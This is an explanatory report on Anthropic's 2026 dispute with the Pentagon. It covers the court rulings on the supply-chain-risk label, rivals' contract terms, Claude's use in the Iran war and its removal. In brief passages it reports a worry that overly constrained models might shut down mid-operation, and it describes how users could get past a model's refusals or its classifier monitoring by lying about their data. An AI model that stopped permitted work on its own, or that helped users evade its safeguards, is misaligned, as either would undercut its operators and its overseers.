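Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, and found the balance favored the government. They did not decide in that ruling whether the designation was lawful, but agreed to hear the case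 quickly.

At the argument on 19 May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, Bloomberg Government reported. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) reported that both sides faced hard questions but that Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach". Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing rules but instead invoked a rarely used law.

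The judges asked for more written arguments two days later. After Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider the designation, the court combined the case with a second petition, apparently challenging that refusal, and asked for another round of briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary.

### The majority's ruling

Katsas wrote the opinion of 25 September, and Rao joined it. Trump had appointed both of them. They rejected every argument Anthropic made.

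Their reading of Section 4713 depended on the words "otherwise manipulate". Following a dictionary, they took "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something, which a company can do to a product without deceiving anyone or intending harm.

Katsas then applied this reading to Claude in the D.C. Circuit opinion. He relied on the model's past refusals and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation, and concluded that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk.

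That reasoning treats Claude's training, which can cause refusals, and the two disputed contract terms as one problem. Katsas could reply that a supplier willing to build some limits into its product might build in others, and that the military cannot easily check for them.

The majority ruled that a hearing after the exclusion satisfied due process, because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair chance to contest it.

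Katsas agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw "no causal connection" between the speech and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his account of the timeline. The department gave Anthropic a $200 million agreement in July 2025 although it knew the company's views, and it kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January. It acted only after Amodei refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, writing that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official action is lawful and that the post was mainly about the contract.

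The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic would have avoided the designation by signing. It does not show that the company's speech played no part, because an official can have two reasons for the same act. Michael had cited Anthropic's conduct in the press as one reason the risk had grown, which is hard to reconcile with a finding of no connection. The court might more cautiously have found that the speech contributed to the decision but that the department would have excluded Anthropic without it.

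### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, would have ruled for Anthropic because she thought the company did not fit Section 4713's definition of a supply chain risk. (One published case summary states the opposite, apparently because it omits the word "not".) She did not need to rule on free speech because she had already decided that the law did not authorize the exclusion.

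Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) quotes Henderson's main argument, which is about the word "manipulate." In the majority's sense, a person "manipulates" a doorknob by turning it or a gas pedal by pressing it. Henderson accepted that the word can mean this, but she thought judges should read it alongside the words around it, which describe sabotage and malicious functions. In that context, she wrote, "manipulate" more naturally refers to subversive acts that are deliberate and deceptive.

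Everyday lists raise a similar problem. If a park sign bans "knives, guns, or other dangerous items", a visitor would not expect the ban to cover a cup of hot coffee, though coffee can burn people.

The majority's reading has some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in Section 4713 where the older law has "an adversary", and it applied "maliciously" only to introducing an unwanted function. It also added "extract data", which a company might do for ordinary commercial reasons. These choices suggest Congress wanted the newer law to reach further.

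But if "manipulate" just means "control", as in manipulating a doorknob, the definition covers almost every software supplier. Each one controls the design of its product and so affects what the product will and won't do. Congress would then have had little reason to mention sabotage. The risk must still be significant and the exclusion necessary, but officials decide both questions and judges rarely overrule them. Henderson's reading seems better, because it doesn't make the rest of the list redundant.

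### Why the courts disagreed

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, while the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether "any person" might "manipulate" a product. A judge could reasonably answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Only Section 3252 requires the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk.

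The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an order to private companies that the government's own lawyers would not defend. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only one department's decision about what it and its contractors would buy for the department's work, which looks much more like a customer's choice, and less like a punishment, than the broader measures do.

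But these differences do not explain why the constitutional rulings differed. Both courts applied the same First Amendment, asked whether speech had caused the punishment, and had Hegseth's post. Lin read the post as an official explaining that he was punishing a critic, while Katsas read it as an angry description of a failed negotiation.

Lin and the majority also disagreed about due process. Lin thought the department had to hear from Anthropic before designating it, unless the department could show real urgency. The majority thought notice and a chance to object soon afterward were enough, and Section 4713 allows such a delay when there is an urgent security need. Urgency is difficult to see here, since the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and was still negotiating the day after the designation. The majority's approach is also hard to reconcile with the court's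 own ruling in favor of Hesai a month earlier.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how far each judge trusted the department. Lin wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check", and she saw no sign in the dispute over the overseas operation that Anthropic had tried to interfere. Katsas treated that dispute as a reason for the military to doubt Claude. He wrote that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation, that unconstrained ones might invent targets, and that the president and the secretary must balance those risks.

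Katsas is right that judges are poorly equipped to decide how much risk an army should accept from its software. That is a good reason to let the Pentagon stop using Claude, which Lin also allowed. It is a weaker reason to defer to the Pentagon on what a statute means or why an official acted, because courts routinely decide such questions.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court ("en banc"). Courts rarely grant en banc rehearings. A majority of the active judges must vote for one, usually because the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions or raises a question of exceptional importance. Anthropic says this ruling does both.

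According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own earlier decisions and Lin's judgment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warns in the petition that the Pentagon could now punish any US company for refusing its demands.

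That warning is somewhat overstated because Section 4713 covers only information technology, but it is reasonable within that field. CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, called the decision troubling and said it left contractors less certain about what might count as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

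The government has not publicly answered the petition. The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation, and federal rules bar the winning side from filing a response unless the court asks for one. If it does, government lawyers can rely on the points the majority accepted: that the law covers "any person", that motive is irrelevant, and that Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over a contract term.

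Morse expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, but Henderson's dissent should help Anthropic, since it shows that a judge appointed by a Republican president found the majority's reading too broad.

### What is in force in December 2026

The D.C. Circuit had not ruled on the petition by 20 November and appears not to have done so by early December. The Section 4713 designation stands until the court decides otherwise, so the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its contracts and subcontracts.

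Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and the Section 3252 designation have no effect as long as Lin's ruling stands. Civilian agencies may buy Claude again, though none has to. A company that builds software for the Army may use Claude to serve its hospital customers, but it may not use Claude in its Army work if the Pentagon forbids it.

It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's final judgment. The usual 60-day deadline would have passed in late October if the court entered the judgment on the day of the ruling. The earlier appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerned only the temporary injunction, and a final judgment usually makes such an appeal pointless. If the government did appeal in time, the Ninth Circuit could disagree with the D.C. Circuit about free speech and due process, which would give the Supreme Court a reason to hear the case.

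When the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear a case, it usually cancels the earlier judgment, but Anthropic's designation would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it. If they refuse to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to review it. Even if the company wins, the Pentagon can choose another supplier.

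## What terms did other AI companies accept?

xAI, OpenAI and Google all agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI also got written limits on weapons and surveillance, and it kept control of the software that monitors its models. Google got a statement that its model was not meant for such uses, which probably does not bind the Pentagon. No limit in xAI's deal has become public.

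In mid-February a senior administration official told Axios that one of the three companies had accepted "all lawful purposes" and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. That company was xAI, and on 23 February Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that it had signed on those terms. Google and OpenAI were still negotiating, and the Pentagon had sped up both sets of talks because it might soon need to replace Claude. A source said OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal", but the company reached one four days later.

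### OpenAI's agreement

*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on the afternoon of 27 February that an agreement was taking shape. He announced it that night, hours after Trump had ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. Altman said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Hegseth had just refused to give Anthropic those guarantees, so observers suspected that OpenAI's were weaker, as Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* noted.

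OpenAI published extracts from its contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's restrictions. But the contract begins by allowing "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused, so the protection depends on the clauses that follow and on how OpenAI runs the model.

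### The weapons clause

Under the contract, the department may not use OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is much narrower than the red line because it forbids only what another rule already forbids. No US statute requires human control of weapons, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. If senior officials approved an autonomous weapon under the directive, the clause would probably allow OpenAI's model to direct it.

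Amodei objected that Hegseth could change the directive on his own. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models would stay under the current standards even if the government loosened them. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date and could be read to mean whatever policy is in force at the time. The question became practical in June, when Trump ordered the department to update the directive.

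OpenAI relied more heavily on a technical limit. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices, meaning equipment in the field, such as a drone, that runs the model itself. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only supply does rule out drones that must keep working after they lose their connection. But while a drone is connected, a model in a distant data center could pick a target from its pictures and send back the order to fire.

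### The surveillance clause

The first version added very little. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but almost every government program has some constraint, and the department already had to follow the laws it listed.

After criticism from the public and its own employees, OpenAI reopened the terms of its Pentagon deal. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). On 2 March the company published an amendment that bans "intentionally" using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban also covers "deliberate" tracking or monitoring with personal data that the government has bought.

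The amendment adds to existing law, since the government considers such purchases legal. It covers Amodei's main example of the danger. It is also broader than Anthropic's restriction in one respect, because it does not contain the word "mass", so deliberately monitoring a single American would seem to break it.

Critics focused on the qualifying words. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official called "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". Like the Pentagon's own manual, the word may leave unprotected those Americans whose records turn up in data bought to find foreigners. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that is partly funded by Anthropic. The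 clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it forbids only illegal surveillance.

OpenAI also said the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That promise does not appear in the two sentences OpenAI published. Carson did not believe the promise was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would settle the matter. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told a critic she was not obligated to share the contract's language.

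Mulligan had also written that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyze commercial data at scale. The Pentagon had been doing so for years and said it was legal. Her mistake matters because OpenAI's original assurances depended on existing law prohibiting mass surveillance.

In his leaked message to staff, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", according to The Decoder. Amodei called this the one line that exactly matched the company's worst fear, and Anthropic refused. If his account is right, the Pentagon was willing to accept some written limits, and the two sides were closer than their public statements suggested. His account also helps explain how OpenAI could get a clause on purchased data days later. The choice of words seems to matter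 because "analysis" describes what a computer does with the data, whatever the purpose, while "surveillance" leaves room to argue about whether a particular analysis counts.

### Who could catch a violation?

Anthropic had the clearer rules but almost no way to check whether anyone followed them, because it could not see how the department used Claude Gov.

OpenAI said it would run its own "safety stack", the protective software around its models, and could update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms. The company claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It wrote that other AI companies had weakened their models' safeguards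 and relied mainly on usage policies.

That criticism has some merit, since Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract. But Amodei thought OpenAI's approach was "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model's input doesn't show whether a person will review its answer, whether the records it is given belong to Americans, or whether the government bought them. A user can get past the model's refusals by lying about the data.

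Amodei was right about a single prompt, but somebody who can see all the traffic would find it hard to miss a million requests for profiles of people with American addresses. It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff can see on a classified network, and they probably could not tell the public what they found. Five days after the announcement, Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said the safeguards were "still being negotiated". The Decoder reported that the technical details were supposed to be settled during a three-month implementation period.

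OpenAI did not publicly answer Amodei's technical points one by one. Altman replied indirectly, on political grounds, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, Nolan reported. He told his staff that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*.

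Michael had accused Anthropic of being able to disable Claude in the middle of an operation, which it could not do. Yet the Pentagon accepted an arrangement in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety software around its cloud model, which by its own description gives it more technical control than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or it may have cared more about the wording of the contract than about who controlled the software. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

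The table compares the known terms, including Google's, which came two months later.

| Term | Does it add to existing law and policy? | Would it survive a change in them? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no "lethal autonomous warfare" | Yes | Yes | Anthropic or its contractor, if they learned of a violation |
| OpenAI: no directing autonomous weapons where rules require human control | Very little | OpenAI says yes, but the text is unclear | OpenAI, through its software or by ending the contract |
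| Anthropic: no "mass surveillance of Americans" | Yes, though "mass" has no agreed definition | Yes | Anthropic or its contractor, if they learned of a violation |
| OpenAI: no intentional "domestic surveillance", even with purchased data | Yes, unless "consistent with applicable laws" cancels it | Probably in part | OpenAI, through its software or by ending the contract |
| Google: "not intended for" either use without "appropriate human oversight" | Probably not | There is little to survive | Probably nobody |
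| xAI: no known limit | No | No | Nobody |

### Google's agreement

Google signed a contract in late April that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The company confirmed this on 28 April and called the contract an extension of an agreement from the previous November.

The Information made the terms of Google's contract with the Pentagon public, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarized them. The contract states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said this wording has no legal weight. It indicates that such uses would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a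 legal policy institute at New York University, said "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily mean that a person must be involved between identifying a target and firing.

Another clause denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful government operational decisions. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI said it kept full control of its own. An Anthropic employee who asked about the Maduro raid could at least point to a restriction, but a Google employee with the same question would have nothing in the contract to rely on.

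Google said in its defense that it was providing access to its commercial models "with industry-standard practices and terms", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The company said it remained committed to the "consensus" against both uses. In February it had also left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. A company doesn't need a contract clause to refuse to build a weapon itself, but once it has sold general access to a model on classified networks, it may never learn whether someone else is using the model to build one.

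By then, Google and OpenAI both claimed to have the same red lines as Anthropic on military uses of AI, and Anthropic was the only major AI developer without a Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Only Anthropic had insisted on a flat ban on uses that crossed those lines.

### The eight companies on classified networks

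On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* said the companies would put their AI on the department's secret and most highly classified networks for "lawful operational use". Oracle's announcement used the phrase "for lawful use" (Oracle (2026)).

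Of the eight companies on the list, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were included largely for their computing infrastructure, and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model to the public. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the companies were still finalizing details when the Pentagon made its announcement, and the Pentagon did not disclose when the models would be available or what it was paying.

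Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Hegseth in July for the full contracts. The questions in her letter are a fair guide to what remained secret (Warren (2026)):

- whether all eight companies had the same terms
- whether OpenAI's language in May was still the language it had published in February
- how xAI's February terms differed from the May ones
- whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic

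The most important question for judging the Pentagon's conduct is whether it gave a rival a limit it had refused Anthropic. If it did, the dispute was partly about Anthropic itself. OpenAI's amendment suggests that this may have happened, but nobody outside the talks can check without seeing Anthropic's final drafts.

Some records came out in September after The Intercept sued for them. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) wrote that they showed an "intimate relationship" between the military and all four AI developers, including Anthropic. The full terms for the classified networks still do not appear to be public.

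### Employees' objections

Employees at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic before their companies signed. More than 900 people at Google publicly urged the company to back Anthropic's red lines, and many at OpenAI signed open letters calling for the same.

Complaints from OpenAI's staff and the public led to the amendment on purchased data within three days of the announcement. OpenAI was unusually vulnerable to criticism because it had signed on the night Anthropic was punished and had published language that lawyers could examine for flaws.

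On 27 April about 600 Google employees, many from its AI laboratory DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that secrecy would prevent even Google's representatives from knowing how the military used the company's models. Google signed its Pentagon contract the same day. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, then defended the contract to employees, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026).

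A similar protest had worked in 2018, when thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and became wary of defense work (Fortune, 2026). It also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise in 2025. The employees protesting in 2026 wanted Google to give up a whole line of business that its competitors had already entered, rather than a single project as in 2018.

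The opposition included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by lobbying Dean and writing directly to the chief executive, and eventually resigned. He says senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and that after it signed, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, maintained that its AI principles had not changed.

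A Google director quit in June and said management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October, DeepMind research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's current military contracts (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several other Google employees who had resigned or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

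DeepMind employees in Britain have since taken a more formal step by seeking union recognition. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles labor disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a recognition ballot. About 1,000 employees would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company said it had acted in good faith and respected employees' right to decide. A recognized union would give employees a way to keep raising the issue, but it could not cancel the contract. None of these protests is known to have changed Google's terms.

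### How the other deals affected Anthropic

The rivals' willingness to sign made Anthropic easier to threaten. When Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns, only xAI had signed for classified work. Google and OpenAI were still negotiating, but Hegseth could reasonably expect both to agree. OpenAI's deal three days later let the Pentagon cut off Anthropic and announce a well-known replacement on the same day. Amodei accused Altman of "undercutting our public support" and so making it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic.

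OpenAI said it wanted to calm the conflict, had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Its amendment may have briefly helped the talks. Two days after OpenAI published it, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close", but no evidence connects the two events.

The threat of replacement was also weaker than it sounded, because signing a contract does not put a working model on a classified network. Even on the unclassified GenAI.mil, Grok and ChatGPT did not join Gemini until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had refused together in February, xAI would have been the Pentagon's only willing supplier among the four. Each company that signed afterward made holding out more damaging for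 Anthropic and less of a problem for the Pentagon.

With eight companies signed up, the Pentagon had much less reason to offer Anthropic an exception, and officials seem to have understood this. Warren cited a New York Times report that they hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use". Michael said publicly that the Pentagon had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and diversifying was sensible whatever Anthropic did.

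## What did the break change for the military and for Anthropic?

The military still used Claude in the war on Iran, which began the day after Hegseth announced the ban. The Pentagon spent the next seven months replacing the model, and by early October it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business and some private deals, but the losses it documented in court were much smaller than the billions of dollars its executives feared.

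### Claude in the war on Iran

US forces used Claude through the Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and intelligence reports, and shows the results on a screen where yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue boxes mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike. An operator can approve or reject each target, put the approved ones in order and send the decision directly to a weapon system.

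The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude, had suggested, located and prioritized targets in Iran, and that US forces had struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* cites a source familiar with Claude's military capabilities who described a more modest role, saying Claude mainly sorted through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarized them and picked out what mattered. The two accounts are compatible, because a summary that makes a site look more important can move it up the target list.

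Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said a person was still in the loop, but AI was doing work that used to take days.

It is hard to tell how much of this speed came from Claude. Maven's older image-recognition software had reportedly raised the number of targets from fewer than 100 a day to about 1,000, and language models were supposed to raise it to 5,000. So the military could, in principle, have reached Montgomery's figure without a language model. Planners had probably also chosen many of the first day's targets before the war began.

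The war was an early test of Emil Michael's fear that Anthropic might abandon the military during a fight. Anthropic could not switch off the models the department was running, but it could have withdrawn its engineers or publicly demanded that the military stop using Claude. Instead, The Washington Times (2026) reported, Amodei said on 5 March that the company's "most important priority right now" was making sure troops did not lose important tools during major combat. The same day, Trump told Politico he had fired Anthropic "like dogs".

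### The strike on a school in Minab

One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International said it killed 156 people, including 120 children, and called it an unlawful US attack. Human Rights Watch said investigators should examine it as a possible war crime.

Press accounts attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. If an old record listed a building as a military site, Maven could have displayed it correctly and still led an officer to approve the wrong target. A language model summarizing the record would probably have repeated the error, and a hurried analyst might have too.

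No public evidence shows that Claude was involved in this strike. Amodei said in a June Bloomberg interview that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with it. That is believable, because the company could not see what military users typed into the model. Amodei added that such use would not have crossed either of Anthropic's red lines, since a person makes the final decision to strike.

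Amodei's second point shows how little the weapons restriction covered. Anthropic wanted a person to make the decision, but neither of its two restrictions set a minimum time for deciding or a limit on the age of the evidence. A commander could have given officers one minute per target and still complied with the weapons restriction.

The restriction could not have prevented a person from approving a bad target, which is what press accounts suggest happened at Minab. The Pentagon would have had to prevent that through its own rules for checking targets, whichever company supplied the model. The restriction might have prevented a strike in which software picked the school and attacked it without human review.

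### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the removal order in early March. It covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare, among others, and gave contractors the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and a unit that wanted one had to show that its work was "mission-critical", that it had no workable alternative, and that it had a plan to reduce the risk.

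Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that Davies then issued a second memorandum on 2 April, which moved the deadline by restarting the 180 days.

| Order | Date | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memorandum | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memorandum | 2 April | 29 September |
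| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors | 9 July | 1 September |

The two memoranda are almost identical, but Davies dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk" from the second without explaining why. Judge Lin had suspended one of the two designations a week earlier, so the department's lawyers may have wanted an order that did not depend on the label.

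The change was slow to reach the whole military and its contractors. In April, the drone maker General Atomics was still notifying suppliers that the Pentagon considered Claude an unacceptable risk (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026). The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, although the order was less than a page long. Seven weeks later, its research laboratory wrote to contractors, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. A contractor that first learned of the requirement from this letter had 23 days to find and report every use.

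Finding where Claude was in use was difficult because software companies build on one another's products. A contractor might use a document-search program without knowing that it sends each question to Claude. A contractor that found Claude had to choose another model, test it on the same work and adjust any software that relied on how Claude answers.

Some smaller companies began replacing Claude without waiting for instructions. Ten defense start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had started doing so in their defense work within days of the ban, the firm's managing partner told CNBC, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

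The Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

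Contractors had faced the possibility that a court would make the Pentagon undo the whole project, but that became much less likely on 25 September, four days before the deadline, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven.

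If that is accurate, the removal finished about a month after Hegseth's original date. The delay was short for a change that affected so many systems during a war. The timing also suggests that the insiders who thought competitors would need months to catch up were roughly right.

### What the removal cost the military

The Pentagon has not published a total cost, and contractors probably bore much of it. Trade associations told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures had left their members with canceled contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray". Some members had to redesign products they sold to the government. The associations were describing all the measures, including the broad ban on business with Anthropic that Lin later suspended, so removing Claude from military systems caused only part of the disruption.

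Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. He had reasons to say so, since he had led the fight with Anthropic and his financial disclosures had listed stock in xAI. The comparison may also have been unfair, because the department had little reason to install new versions of Claude after ordering its removal. Users may have compared the latest ChatGPT with a Claude model several months old.

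Having several suppliers more plausibly helped the Pentagon. By September it could choose a model to suit the task, which it could not do on its classified networks in February.

An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less satisfied. The official paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Claude had never been on that platform, and adding it would not have removed those limits. The comparison shows how far the Pentagon's everyday tools lagged behind commercial ones, but it is weak evidence of what the military lost by giving up Claude.

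There is no public sign that the removal caused a military operation to fail or that Davies granted any exemptions. Either could have happened on classified systems without becoming public. The best-documented exception to the break involved a newer Anthropic model.

### Why the government wanted Mythos

On 7 April, five days after Davies's second memorandum, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. The company limited access to selected organizations so they could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

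Officials could hardly ignore such a model. If a government understood the model, it could repair its own systems before an enemy attacked them with a similar tool. An intelligence agency might also want to use the model for attacks.

Anthropic had briefed senior officials from several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, and it later gave government partners access. It also paid for work to secure important software, at no cost to its national security customers. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. The talks were described to the court as "productive and constructive".

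News reports around that time named three parts of the government that were preparing to use Mythos or had already started:

- The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money and run their programs, was writing procedures that would let them use it.
- NASA was beginning to use it, about seven weeks after cutting off at least some access to Anthropic's services.
- The NSA was also beginning to use it.

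NASA was free to do this, because Lin had suspended Trump's order to civilian agencies in March. But the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, so the remaining designation and the removal order both applied to it. It was still using Mythos in June, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). In a national security memorandum on AI that month, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict the government's use of their models, but he allowed limited waivers for pressing needs. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA's work with Mythos was one such need.

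It is unclear how this fits with the Pentagon's statement in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The NSA may have stopped using Mythos by then, or the department may not have counted uses covered by a waiver.

Lin pointed out that the government's interest in Mythos was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own models. The interest makes sense if officials mainly objected to depending on a supplier that set conditions. They had good substitutes for a model that summarized intelligence reports, but perhaps none equal to Mythos. Anthropic's two restrictions also mattered less for cybersecurity work, since its military policy already permitted offensive cyber operations. Both sides could work together on cybersecurity without compromising on weapons or surveillance.

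### What Anthropic lost

When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, at least five were using or testing it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic had more to lose in the private sector, and its executives gave the court several examples of the damage. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes their statements from early March:

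| Loss | Size | How closely it was tied to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon work | More than $150 million a year | Directly, and the designation still blocks this work |
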